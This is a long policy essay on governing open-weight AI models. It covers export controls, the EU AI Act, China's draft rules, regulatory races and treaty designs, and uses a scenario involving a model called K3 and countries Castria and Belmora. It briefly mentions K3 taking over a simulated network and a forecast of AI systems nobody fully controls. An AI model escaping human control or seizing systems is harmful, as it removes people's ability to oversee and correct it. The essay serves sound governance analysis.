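The United States came close to controlling exports of model weights in January 2025. The Biden administration's rule capping chip sales also created an export category for weights (ECCN 4E091). A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 calculations. The rule did not cover models with published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to the whole world without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI outside the controls.

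The exemption is consistent with American export rules, which generally don't cover published information. A rule against publishing could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

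The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Nothing has replaced it, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). That August, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models. The government could perhaps try to stop a dangerous release with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but the letter would have to arrive before the weights were uploaded. Nobody has tested whether using a letter this way would be legal.

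The EU's AI Act is more lenient towards open-source models unless they are very capable. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies that build on their models. It still has duties on copyright and training data, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which probably include K3. K3 may not count as open source anyway, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, as *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes.

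The EU can legally demand as much of Moonshot as of OpenAI, but some of the duties assume that the developer still controls the model. Moonshot can assess K3's risks before it publishes the weights, but afterwards it cannot see most misuse and so cannot report it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds gaps of this kind in the Act and its code of practice. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3 from the European market, the copies on computers in Europe and elsewhere would still work.

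China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 come closer to regulating publication. They would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June did almost the opposite, cutting off foreigners' use of hosted models while American law did not restrict published weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense if the concern is irreversible harm, because a developer can shut down a hosted service.

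The draft would still exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, including K3's weights, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the government may be able to check it first. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October announcement by an account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

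The draft would treat some technologies more strictly. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model like K3 can do some of both, but it is unclear whether that would bring it under the controls. The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

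### Why Beijing has allowed the releases

The Chinese government has always been able to stop these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. He also argues that President Xi Jinping has not settled the matter. In a speech the day after K3's launch, Xi encouraged open source but also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

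China benefits considerably when its developers publish their models' weights. These developers have too few chips to both train new models and serve all their users, but other people can run a published model on their own chips. Start-ups that give their models away attract investors and staff, and foreigners who build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services. Free models also undercut the expensive American ones. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have, and that Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run it offline on secret data.

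Webster thinks hacking is more likely than fear of dissidents to change Chinese officials' minds, because people in China have to identify themselves to get online and the state already monitors what they do there. If a Chinese model gave criminals the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, they could use it against Chinese systems, and foreigners might blame China for a disaster elsewhere, as many did over Covid. But an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and China was vulnerable to foreign hackers before any of these models existed, so Webster finds it hard to say what level of ability would be too much for Beijing.

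A demonstration that a model could help someone design a new pathogen might also alarm officials. They could respond without banning open releases, for example by requiring developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data or to train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Filtering the data would probably stay effective longer, since users can train a refusal away but would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

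Several Chinese experts pointed out to Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably run into any extraordinary danger first. Officials may believe that this would give them time to block a Chinese release. This strategy is reasonable if the danger becomes obvious within a few months and the Americans tell others. It would fail if somebody discovered a new way of misusing a model a year after its release, when the weights of a similar Chinese model were already public.

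Much of this reasoning is about harm to China. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has better models. That could be true of China but not of a small country with badly protected hospitals. If so, Beijing is closer to Weitzman's free driver than to an honest regulator that has made a mistake.

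The policy could change fairly quickly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) warned before K3 existed that nothing guarantees the Chinese government's continued support for open weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, has proposed that developers only file paperwork for basic models but pass a security assessment for frontier ones, and that they generally not publish technology that bears on national security.

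Companies may also choose to stop publishing weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, probably for business reasons, but resumed publishing with Qwen 3.8.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Any danger from open-weight models usually appears first in closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model of early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, and UK AISI had put it at four to seven in July. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the gap had shrunk during the year.

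The larger gap in cybersecurity matches the testers' findings on K3, which beat Fable 5 on a web design leaderboard but was far behind the best American models at hacking. If a lag of six or seven months persists, then by about February 2027 people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the leading American models of July 2026.

Receiving countries can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare. Suppose that a closed model first becomes able to break into a common type of hospital software on 1 January. The software company needs two months to fix the flaws, and hospitals need four more to install the update, so they are safe by 1 July. If open-weight models are seven months behind, nobody can download a model with the same ability until 1 August, and the hospitals have a month to spare. A four-month lag would leave them exposed for two months, and a three-month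 lag for three.

The calculation depends on defenders starting to look for the flaws on the first day, which requires access to the closed model. The American order in June took that access away from everyone abroad. Castria's hospitals would still benefit if an American company fixed flaws in software they also use, but they would be worse off if their software came from a small Castrian supplier that no foreign company had reason to examine. Other dangers take longer to prepare for. A few months is enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

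### What a receiving country can do

Governments that never agreed to the release of K3 can still influence who uses it, where it runs and how much damage it can do. The US Congress has mainly acted through the government's own purchasing. According to Sharma, the defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This protects the Pentagon from faults or hidden biases in those models, but not from hackers who use them. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading models would be lawful in the United States. It would also be least effective against criminals, who already break other laws.

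Duties on hosting companies would affect more users, because many people who want to use K3 will rent chips or pay someone else to run it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act on misuse. A company that offers K3 as a service can put its own classifier in front of the model, check customers' identities and close accounts. This can restore much of the control that Moonshot gave up, though only over that company's customers. A cloud provider that only rents out chips knows much less about what its customers run on them. The US government once proposed rules that would have required cloud providers to report certain foreign customers who trained large models, but never put them into force.

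In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Strict enough liability would probably lead them to stop hosting K3. Users who cared about safety might then lose the best-supervised way to use it, while an attacker could use a host in a country without such a rule.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for all models, whatever country they come from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, SiliconANGLE reports. A receiving country could enforce this by forbidding hosts and software companies to sell access to untested models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* raises concerns about ordinary uses, such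 as a company building a product on a model that nobody has checked. The rule would help with those uses, but a criminal with a private copy would ignore it.

Amodei puts more emphasis on chips. Export controls can do little about K3, because 35 H100s fit into five standard servers and smugglers have moved far larger quantities. They are more useful against the next model, because a developer with fewer chips takes longer to train it, which gives everyone else more time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. However, the controls contribute to the chip shortage, which is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights.

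Washington could also punish the developer. In July and August it was weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict the company's trade with American suppliers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. A credible threat might make Moonshot reconsider its next release, but neither measure would remove existing copies of K3. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans on Chinese models invite retaliation.

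Of these measures, only stronger defences work against every copy, including those in countries with no rules. A hospital with up-to-date software and a backup of its records is safer from both K3 and human hackers. The simulated network that K3 took over had no defenders, so even ordinary precautions may help a lot against models of this ability. But countries that had no say in the release have to pay for their own defences, and a poor country may not be able to afford them before a more capable model arrives.

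### The case for publishing weights

The features that make a harmful release hard to deal with also make a beneficial one valuable. Amodei, who sells closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing power to run them. If a government wrongly forbids a useful model, its citizens can still get it from a country that allowed it.

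Independence from foreign shutdowns has been the most persuasive of these benefits since June. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence with very few conditions and advertised that any company could download it and use it across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. Both must have started preparing their releases before they knew about the order.

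This independence has limits. Sharma accepts that a country can keep a downloaded model forever, but argues that the country will still depend on the supplier for the next version, and often for chips, cloud services and trained staff. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that Europe could replace its dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. Some developers in Southeast Asia reduce this risk by building on both American and Chinese models.

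Open weights also let researchers study a model directly instead of sending it questions through a company's website. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote in an earlier report that open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and make the market less dependent on a few large developers. Competition from free models puts pressure on the prices of closed ones. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that makes the same case and stresses customers' control over technology they rely on. More than 230 companies and organisations joined Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta in supporting it. Many of these supporters profit from open models, and Nvidia sells the chips to run them, but the letter acknowledges that a release is hard to reverse.

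Some opponents of restrictions also argue that the best answer to risky Chinese models is better American ones. Just Security published an article warning that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese development, and Sharma wants the United States to offer good open models together with affordable computing power. This might well work for ministries, hospitals and businesses, which have reasons to prefer a model with sound safeguards. It would do much less about attackers, who will choose whichever model helps them most, however many safer ones are available.

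The case for openness is therefore strong for most models and weak for the few that could do exceptional harm, and a government has to tell them apart before the weights are published. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on software developer Dries Buytaert's website, dri.es, would let a government block a release only if safeguards in products and rules about their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. *Beyond the Binary* proposes basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment, but finds that developers and countries share no standard for deciding when to publish. Two foreign governments had time for a small set of tests in the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights. Keeping K3 as a hosted service for a few months would have allowed much fuller testing while Moonshot could still withdraw the model, but only China could have required that.

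## Do governments loosen their own rules for fear of more permissive rivals?

China's decision to allow K3's release let American opponents of regulation argue that restricting American open-weight models achieves little if people can download Chinese ones. A permissive country can influence other countries' laws in this way even if no developer moves there. Since 2024 several governments have vetoed, delayed or tried to override AI rules, and they or their supporters often pointed to foreign competition. But there is little evidence that a rival's looser rules caused these decisions, and the rules for frontier models became somewhat stricter over the same period.

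### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade the rules. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to activities abroad that affect its citizens. Finally, a company can leave the market, as Google did in China rather than comply with censorship. A country may therefore end up with no rules, rules that companies follow, rules that some companies evade while still selling there, or fewer companies.

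Other governments are playing at the same time. They compete for investment, and companies can play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues speak of regulatory capture when a country's rules mostly reflect what businesses want, and give Ireland's privacy regulator as an example. They think the global game can end in four ways:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion. This works if complying is fairly cheap.
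- **International harmonisation.** Governments agree on common rules or recognise each other's. Companies may support this to save money, as they did when competition authorities brought their merger reviews closer together.
- **Unilateral imposition.** One large market sets the standard for everyone, which is the Brussels effect. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
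- **Global fragmentation.** Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments set their own rules on the things they care about most, such as compute and training data, and cooperate where the benefits are clear, probably in blocs of allies. They consider worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They worry most that rules might become uniform because companies persuade every government to be lenient. One way this could happen is a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules in turn to attract or keep firms.

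Whether a government has reason to follow a more lenient rival depends on whether the harm crosses borders. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth 10 to a country, but the country loses business worth 2 if it keeps the rule after a rival drops the same one. If the rule covers software that screens job applicants, keeping it still protects the country's own applicants, so the country loses 2 by keeping the rule and 10 by dropping it. If the rule covers publishing a dangerous model, a release in the rival country does the harm anyway, so the country loses 12 by keeping the rule and 10 by dropping it.

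No government gains by being the first to drop the rule on dangerous models, since it would gain 2 in business but suffer 10 in harm. The race starts only if some government believes the harm is smaller than 2. One optimistic government can therefore start the race, as in the unilateralist's curse, and the others then follow even though they don't share its optimism.

### Why the EU delayed part of its AI Act

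The EU's law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027. It also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The official reason, given in the preamble, is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected.

This explanation is probably true, though it may be incomplete. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that the standards were available. A government that only wanted to please foreign companies would not have needed to tie the delay to standards. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates.

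Competition was also a motive. The Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS), calls the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and traces it to two reports on Europe's economic weakness by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. EU leaders asked for action on those reports in October 2024, before Donald Trump won his second term, so the wish for lighter rules predates his administration's campaign against the EU's rules.

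That campaign may still have mattered. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported intense pressure from the US government, big technology companies and European groups. EU officials were wary of provoking Trump into starting a trade war or cutting off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine, and a senior official said the EU had been "engaging" with his administration on changes to the Act. PYMNTS, a business news site, mentions his threat of steep tariffs on countries whose technology rules he considered discriminatory. If Europe gave way to such threats, that was coercion rather than a race to the bottom, since a small permissive country could not have applied the same pressure.

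What the EU chose to delay also counts against the race explanation. The delayed rules cover high-risk systems, including software for managing workers, where a strict country can protect its own people whatever other countries do. The duties for general-purpose models, which frontier developers dislike most, stayed on schedule, and the Commission began enforcing them in August 2026. The July law even added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

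### California's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after a year of lobbying by technology companies and California's Chamber of Commerce. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quotes Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House, warning that the bill would "kill California tech".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards whether or not a model was used for anything risky. He said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention any foreign rival. Senator Wiener replied in a press release from the California State Senate that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

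A veto message is a public justification, so it may leave out the main reason for the veto. Twelve days earlier, Newsom had spoken more directly about the industry at a conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that in the same talk he also spoke of a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

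Newsom was evidently afraid of losing companies or investment, but it isn't clear to whom. A coalition letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that strict rules had held back European technology. That argument would have been just as persuasive if no country had looser rules than California. SB 1047 was also unusually demanding. Experts told CSIS that even keen European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

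### Washington's attempts to override the states

American politicians have used the argument from foreign competition most openly against state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress dropped the ban. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In June 2026 two members of Congress from opposite parties published a draft law that would override state rules on AI development for three years but also impose national safety duties much like those the states had adopted.

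Many of these politicians probably fear China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's AI order by saying that the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would restrain its own. He thought China obviously would not.

However, the companies had their own reason to want the state laws gone. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked for relief from state rules and described it as a matter of national security. Their practical complaint was having to follow a patchwork of different laws, which would cost them just as much if China had no AI industry. The administration was also willing to give up some of the US lead for other purposes when it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Fear of China therefore looks more like a useful argument here than the main cause, although it may have won votes from politicians who cared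 little about compliance costs.

### Britain's postponed bill

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising a law on the most powerful AI models. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that in March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump administration. Later that year the government put the bill off for at least another year. Its stated reason, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, was to prepare a wider law that would also deal with copyright. Abiri writes that ministers also worried about scaring off investment.

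Onwurah's warning is an informed suspicion, but she was not in the government and did not cite a decision made for that reason. British reluctance also began well before ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) shows that successive governments have preferred existing regulators and narrow rules since about 2018. Foreign competition was part of the reason from the start, because ministers wanted Britain to attract AI companies after it left the EU. The rival they had in mind was often the EU, which was stricter and might lose companies to a more permissive Britain.

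### Would looser rules buy a lasting lead?

"Regulation Sacrifice" is Abiri's name for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now, win the race and restore order afterwards. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that the rules slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

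Abiri argues against a lasting lead, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much compute. Methods get cheaper, developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, which fits this account.

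Some of the figures exaggerate how close the two countries are. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but any gap shrinks when both models get close to full marks. In July 2026, K3 was still far behind the best American models at hacking.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. The British financial regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorise them by 40%. The FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. These examples show that good regulators are faster than bad ones, but they do not compare regulation with no regulation. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites an American banking law that raised costs by more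 than $50 billion a year.

One of his Chinese examples supports the other side. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. This shows that Chinese developers do face rules, but six months is twice the December lag. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised.

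On security, Abiri argues that rivals soon obtain the same capabilities, so a country that races gains a temporary advantage but accepts permanent risks. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody fully controls.

People who favour speed can reply that a short lead may still be very valuable. The think tank CNAS has argued that the leader in AI gains advantages in intelligence and cyber operations that compound. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority were decisive.

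A lead can also protect people. In the earlier hospital example, hospitals had enough time to fix their software with a seven-month lag, but not with a four-month lag. A rule that delayed American developers by three months and Chinese developers not at all would cut the lag from seven months to four.

This reply is a good defence of having a lead, but it supports only some kinds of deregulation. The hospitals benefit only if somebody spends those months testing the closed model and fixing what it finds, which companies may not do unless a law requires it. Rules also differ greatly in how much delay they cause. A developer can write and publish a safety plan without delaying a training run, whereas a licence that takes six months could use up the whole lead. The case for speed is therefore a reasonable argument against long approval procedures that only one country adopts, but a poor one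 against a law like California's SB 53.

### "China will do it anyway"

Opponents of regulation often reduce the issue to the claim that China will do it anyway. They have a point about published weights, since an American ban would not have stopped K3.

The claim is much weaker for training. China has far less compute than the United States, so an American limit on the largest training runs would probably delay the most dangerous capabilities instead of moving them to China. Chinese developers also learn from American models and research, and catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so they might slow down somewhat if American developers did.

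China regulates hosted models more strictly than the United States in some ways. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments and algorithm filings for generative AI services offered to the public, and their content must respect "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. These rules are mostly about content and do not apply to models that companies use only internally, so they tell us little about how China would treat a model that helps people build weapons. But they show that China accepts some delay to its own companies when its government cares enough about the risk.

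Competition influenced those rules. Between the draft and the final version, Chinese regulators removed a general licensing requirement and a demand that outputs be accurate, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri cautions that Chinese officials deliberate in private, so scholars must infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts.

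Chinese officials also complain about American behaviour much as Americans complain about theirs. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' progress. If each government expects the other to reject limits, both will reject them, and each will then have evidence that its expectation was right.

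### Where the rules became stricter

Places with the most to lose from driving AI companies away have still passed new laws, which one would not expect in a race to the bottom. California, home to many of the leading companies, adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Illinois followed in 2026. All three states acted while the federal government was trying to discourage such laws.

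The California and New York laws apply to developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. California normally gives them 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The final laws left out the toughest provisions that had been proposed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that ban. They also removed mandatory outside evaluations from both the New York and California bills. CSIS attributes such changes mainly to opposition from domestic industry. The outcome resembles DeSombre's finding about shipping,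 in that states without rules adopted some while the most ambitious proposals were weakened.

CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, thinks American, European and company safety procedures converged more because the same people were involved than because of the Brussels effect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that wrote the EU code, and the same few companies lobbied on nearly every text. The texts still differ in scope: the EU's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of California's, and the EU also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. Governments have therefore harmonised procedures more than Lancieri and colleagues expected, but they still disagree about what is dangerous.

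The convergence doesn't prove that governments would keep burdensome rules if a rival's were looser. CSIS included no Chinese law in its comparison, and the shared duties are light enough that a company has little to gain by escaping them. No authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, as the company chose to do. A law that kept a country's best models off the market for months would be a much harder test of whether its government could tolerate looser rules elsewhere.

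Leading American companies, including OpenAI, called for limits on frontier AI in autumn 2026. Their support may be self-interested, since a limit on the most capable models could protect companies already near it from competitors that are catching up, and large companies can most easily afford the compliance costs. Their positions have also changed with the political climate. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and two years later it asked Washington for protection from state laws. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the companies want limits that their competitors would also have to accept, so their support is little evidence of whether any of them, or any government, would hold back alone.

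## What would an international agreement need in order to stop a permissive country?

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the most permissive country can avoid its obligations by not signing. That country may also profit from staying out by attracting business that other countries turn away. An agreement therefore has to influence outsiders indirectly, usually through non-party measures, which are penalties or trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty.

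### Three ways to influence outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Refrigerators and spray cans commonly contained CFCs. If only some countries had stopped production, factories elsewhere could have supplied everyone. The parties therefore stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also refused refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out could keep its factories but would lose most of its foreign customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the threat to its exports was probably one reason.

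Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the UN Environment Programme says the parties have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. The trade restrictions contributed to this, but so did the substitutes that chemical companies found and the billions of dollars that rich countries paid into a fund for poorer countries' costs. The restrictions did not help detect cheating by members. Illegal production, much of it in eastern China, raised world emissions of one CFC by about 25% after 2012, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018, after comparing years of air samples.

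The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, uses blacklists instead. In the 1990s Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, licensed about 400 banks that had no offices there and no proper supervision. FATF listed Nauru in 2000 and called for countermeasures in 2001, which made foreign banks wary of dealing with the island. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005. FATF listed 23 countries and territories in that first round, and the last came off in 2006.

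FATF can't fine anyone. Banks do most of the enforcing, because business with a listed country brings extra checks and legal risk. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on FATF's milder "grey" list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

But blacklisting has not persuaded Iran or North Korea, which had little foreign banking business left to lose. Countries can also pass laws to get off the list and then not enforce them. In a 2022 review, FATF found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively.

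The third tool removes the haven's advantage. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Suppose a German company makes €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The company pays the haven €5 million, and Germany collects the missing €10 million. If Germany doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low rate no longer saves the company money, so the haven has a reason to charge 15% and collect the €10 million itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% in 2025. The OECD estimated in 2024 that the minimum tax would reduce the share of multinational profits taxed below 15% from about 36% to 7%.

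The United States had helped negotiate this deal, but Congress never adopted it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the country. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7 agreed that June to exempt groups with American parent companies from the taxes that other countries collect when a haven does not, and more than 140 countries accepted this in January 2026. A haven can still charge American companies the full 15%. The rules therefore changed Bermuda's law but did not bind the United States.

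For AI, the nearest equivalent is for a home country to apply its own rules to its companies' training abroad. Those rules don't affect developers based in the permissive country, and someone who gives weights away leaves no profit for another government to tax.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining trade restrictions with something like FATF's lists. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the developers, so foreign inspectors would have fewer opportunities to learn trade secrets.

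Aviation offers a precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It doesn't ban airlines itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out airlines from a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. Port-state control puts similar pressure on shipping registries.

To be certified, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10^24 calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries chips or other inputs.

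If Belmora stayed out, Castria and the other members would therefore refuse Heron and anything made with it, and would not sell Belmora new chips. Castria might be tempted to ignore the ban and buy cheaply from Belmora. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Punishing a holdout usually takes a new political decision, which each country would like to leave to others, but under this rule a country would have to act to avoid punishing Belmora.

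The organisation could start with a small group of like-minded countries, but its pressure depends on most of the large markets joining. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others might follow and the mandatory restrictions could collapse. They cite a study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but it may partly be because governments choose trade measures for problems that are easier to solve.

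The import ban would be hard to apply to AI. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell whether an engineer used Heron to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would also do little about published weights, and the proposal leaves out military AI. The ban would work best on hosted models, whose developers want paying customers in other countries.

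### A worldwide limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter draft, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The agreement would forbid all training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The largest runs of 2025 were about 350 times the upper limit, so the agreement would end frontier training in member countries too. People could keep using existing models.

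Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10^22 calculations and about two years to do 10^24, the upper limit, so an owner with fewer chips could reach that limit only very slowly.

A fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a training run of 1.2 × 10^22 calculations would achieve what once took 10^24, and 16 H100s could finish it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and on better AI chips. This restriction is probably the draft's most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they would normally consider it a bad idea.

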